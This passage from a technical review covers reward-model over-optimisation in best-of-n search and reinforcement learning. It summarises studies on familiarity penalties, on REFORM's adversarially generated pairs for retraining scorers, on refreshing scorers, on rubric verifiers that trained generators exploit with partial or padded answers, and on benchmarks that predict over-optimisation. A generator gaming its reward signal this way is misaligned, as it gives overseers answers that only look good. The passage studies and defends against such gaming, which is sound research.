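On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. Nearly all of this gain remained when the system ignored the reward model's score and returned the most familiar answer. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and score combined. On BigBench-Hard, the answer the reward model scored highest among 512 was almost never right. These results show that the reward model was unsuitable for those tasks, but not that familiarity is generally a better guide than a learned score. A penalty could override useful information from a strong reward model, and the main experiments don't test this.

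Part of the gain also seems to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, but the reward model often favoured long answers that didn't do this. In one example, it ranked a wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. According to the paper, most answers to easier problems contain the right number, and the penalty helps there by filtering out badly formatted ones. A simple program could also filter these out. The very low accuracy on MATH-500 also suggests a problem with formatting or length limits, since Liu and colleagues measured 26.0% for single attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family.

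Further tests support the use of the reward model's own hidden states. When the predictor learned to imitate a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any penalty strength. More elaborate predictors roughly halved the error on the hidden states, but the answers selected with them were slightly worse, probably because these predictors could also predict the states of unusual text.

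The paper's theoretical analysis treats an answer as a list of features, some of which the reward model has learned to score correctly. The true reward depends only on those features, but the score also depends on the other, unfamiliar ones. If both groups contribute equally to the variance of the score, best-of-n achieves only 71% of the best candidate's quality, however many candidates it draws. With a suitable penalty on the unfamiliar features, this share approaches 100% as n grows. The result relies on unfamiliar features never making an answer better, but in a search for new molecules or unusual proofs, they might be what makes a candidate valuable.

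### Training on discovered errors

Developers can also look for the scorer's mistakes and add them to its training data. Lightman and colleagues did this when they asked people to label wrong solutions that their reward model rated highly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate such examples automatically with a method called REFORM:

1. Train a reward model on pairs of answers, and select the 5% of pairs that it ranks correctly with the most confidence.
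2. Have a generator that follows the preferences write a new answer to each selected question. At each word, choose among the likely continuations the one that the reward model scores lowest. The result should be a good answer with a low score.
3. Have a generator trained on reversed preferences write another answer, this time choosing the continuations with the highest scores. The result should be a bad answer with a high score.
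4. Keep a new good answer if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer if it scores above the original good one.
5. Add these pairs to the data with the correct order, and train the reward model again.

The method added about 10% more pairs to each of two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. Pathmanathan and Huang then altered test answers by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capitals. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% and from 68.8% to 67.0%. These drops, of about three and nine pairs, are small enough to be due to chance.

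In best-of-16, the retrained model selected answers that were as harmless as before or slightly more so. Pathmanathan and Huang did not test larger searches, so it is unknown whether their method delays over-optimisation. They relied on the two generators to produce good and bad answers as intended and did not have people check the new labels, though they suggest adding this check. They don't claim that the method finds every kind of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* considers it impossible to compile a complete list of exploits, which is its main argument for penalising unfamiliar answers in general.

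### Refreshing the scorer

A corrected scorer can become unreliable again if the generator changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in reinforcement learning, with a generator that proposes changes to how other language models learn, such as a different optimiser. Testing a proposal means training a model, which takes about 45 hours on one processor in one of the paper's examples. A second language model, GPT-6 Sol, therefore predicted the gain from each proposal, using the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

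At three points during training, they ran the current proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the measured results to the scorer's prompt. They also trained another generator with a scorer that kept only the original 100 results. That scorer ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly early in training but only 37% by the end, which is worse than guessing. The updated scorer, after a fourth update in this longer run, still ranked 61% correctly. By then the two scorers were scoring different proposals, but on the same set of proposals, the scorer ranked 61% of pairs correctly with the updated results and 46% with the original ones.

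The choice of proposals to test mattered as much as the number of tests. The next table compares three ways to allocate 100 extra experiments. The gains are reductions in the trained models' prediction error, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Extra experiments | Average real gain from the generator's proposals |
|---|---|
| Random proposals, added before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current generator | 10.8 |
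| Current proposals with the highest predicted gains | 17.1 |

Lin and colleagues explain that testing the top-rated proposals corrects the scorer's overestimates just before training would reinforce them. In one case, the scorer predicted that changing the optimiser would clearly help, but the change did harm. While the scorer was kept fixed, this change's share of the proposals for one family of models rose from 30% to 79%. After the scorer's first refresh, the share fell to 8%.

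In search, the generator stays the same unless developers replace it, but checking the highest-scoring candidates should help there for the same reason.

### What a stronger verifier can and cannot fix

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much protection a more accurate scorer gives. This study also concerns training, where the generator adapts to the scorer, so its measurements don't apply directly to search. For each medical or scientific question, a *rubric* lists what a good answer should contain, and a language model, the verifier, checks every item. The researchers trained generators with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

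Every 25 training steps, the group counted the items that the verifier newly accepted but all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | Newly accepted items that the panel rejected, medicine | Newly accepted items that the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
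| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier wrongly accepted about seven times as many items as the strong one, though their agreement rates differed much less. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, the generator trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

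Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, left the required point unstated, or made a related but different point. An ensemble of the two would therefore probably keep many of these errors.

Even accurate checking did not guarantee better answers. The panel compared answers from the medical generator before and after training with the strong verifier. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the untrained generator's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or irrelevant material. The trained generator's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. A better verifier can't correct this, because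 the rubrics leave out part of what people want. Best-of-n with the same rubrics would also tend to choose long answers.

### Choosing a scorer that will withstand search

Developers often choose between reward models with a benchmark that counts how often each model scores the better of two answers higher. Such a benchmark can hide the errors that matter most in search. Suppose one model ranks right answers above all wrong ones on 90% of questions and below all of them on the rest. Another model, on every question, ranks 10% of the wrong answers above all the right ones and the rest below them. Both rank 90% of pairs correctly. In a large best-of-n search, the first model picks a right answer on about 90% of questions and the second on almost none.

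Comparing one right answer with several wrong ones distinguishes the two scorers. With nine wrong answers, the first scorer still passes 90% of the time, but the second passes only if it overrates none of the nine, which happens 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 16 benchmark designs on 14 reward models in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and measured each model's *degree of over-optimisation*, which is the area between the proxy and true reward curves divided by the area under the true one. They then calculated what share of the variation in this measure each benchmark explains (r²). In the designs below, a reward model passes a question only if every right answer outscores every wrong one.

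| Right answers | Wrong answers | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as generator | r², Llama-3-8B as generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
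| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the first row comes from the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and predicted almost nothing. The solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written versions 407, so a reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones by length or style. Using wrong answers from many models worked much better than using one wrong answer in several styles, probably because they contain a wider range of mistakes.

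These figures come from only 14 reward models, so the small differences between the best designs may be chance. The measure also rewards high accuracy in best-of-n, which makes some of its correlation with best-of-64 results automatic. Its correlation with reinforcement learning results (r² above 0.7) is better evidence that it captures something general. But Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match their measure. A design with an r² of about 0.9 for over-optimisation reached only 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another design reached more than 0.83.

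Even the best of these benchmarks uses at most ten answers per question, so it would usually miss an exploit that appears once in a thousand answers. Measuring over-optimisation directly covers many more answers, but requires over 500,000 scores for each reward model. A developer planning a large search can first use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, then measure over-optimisation directly only for the rest.
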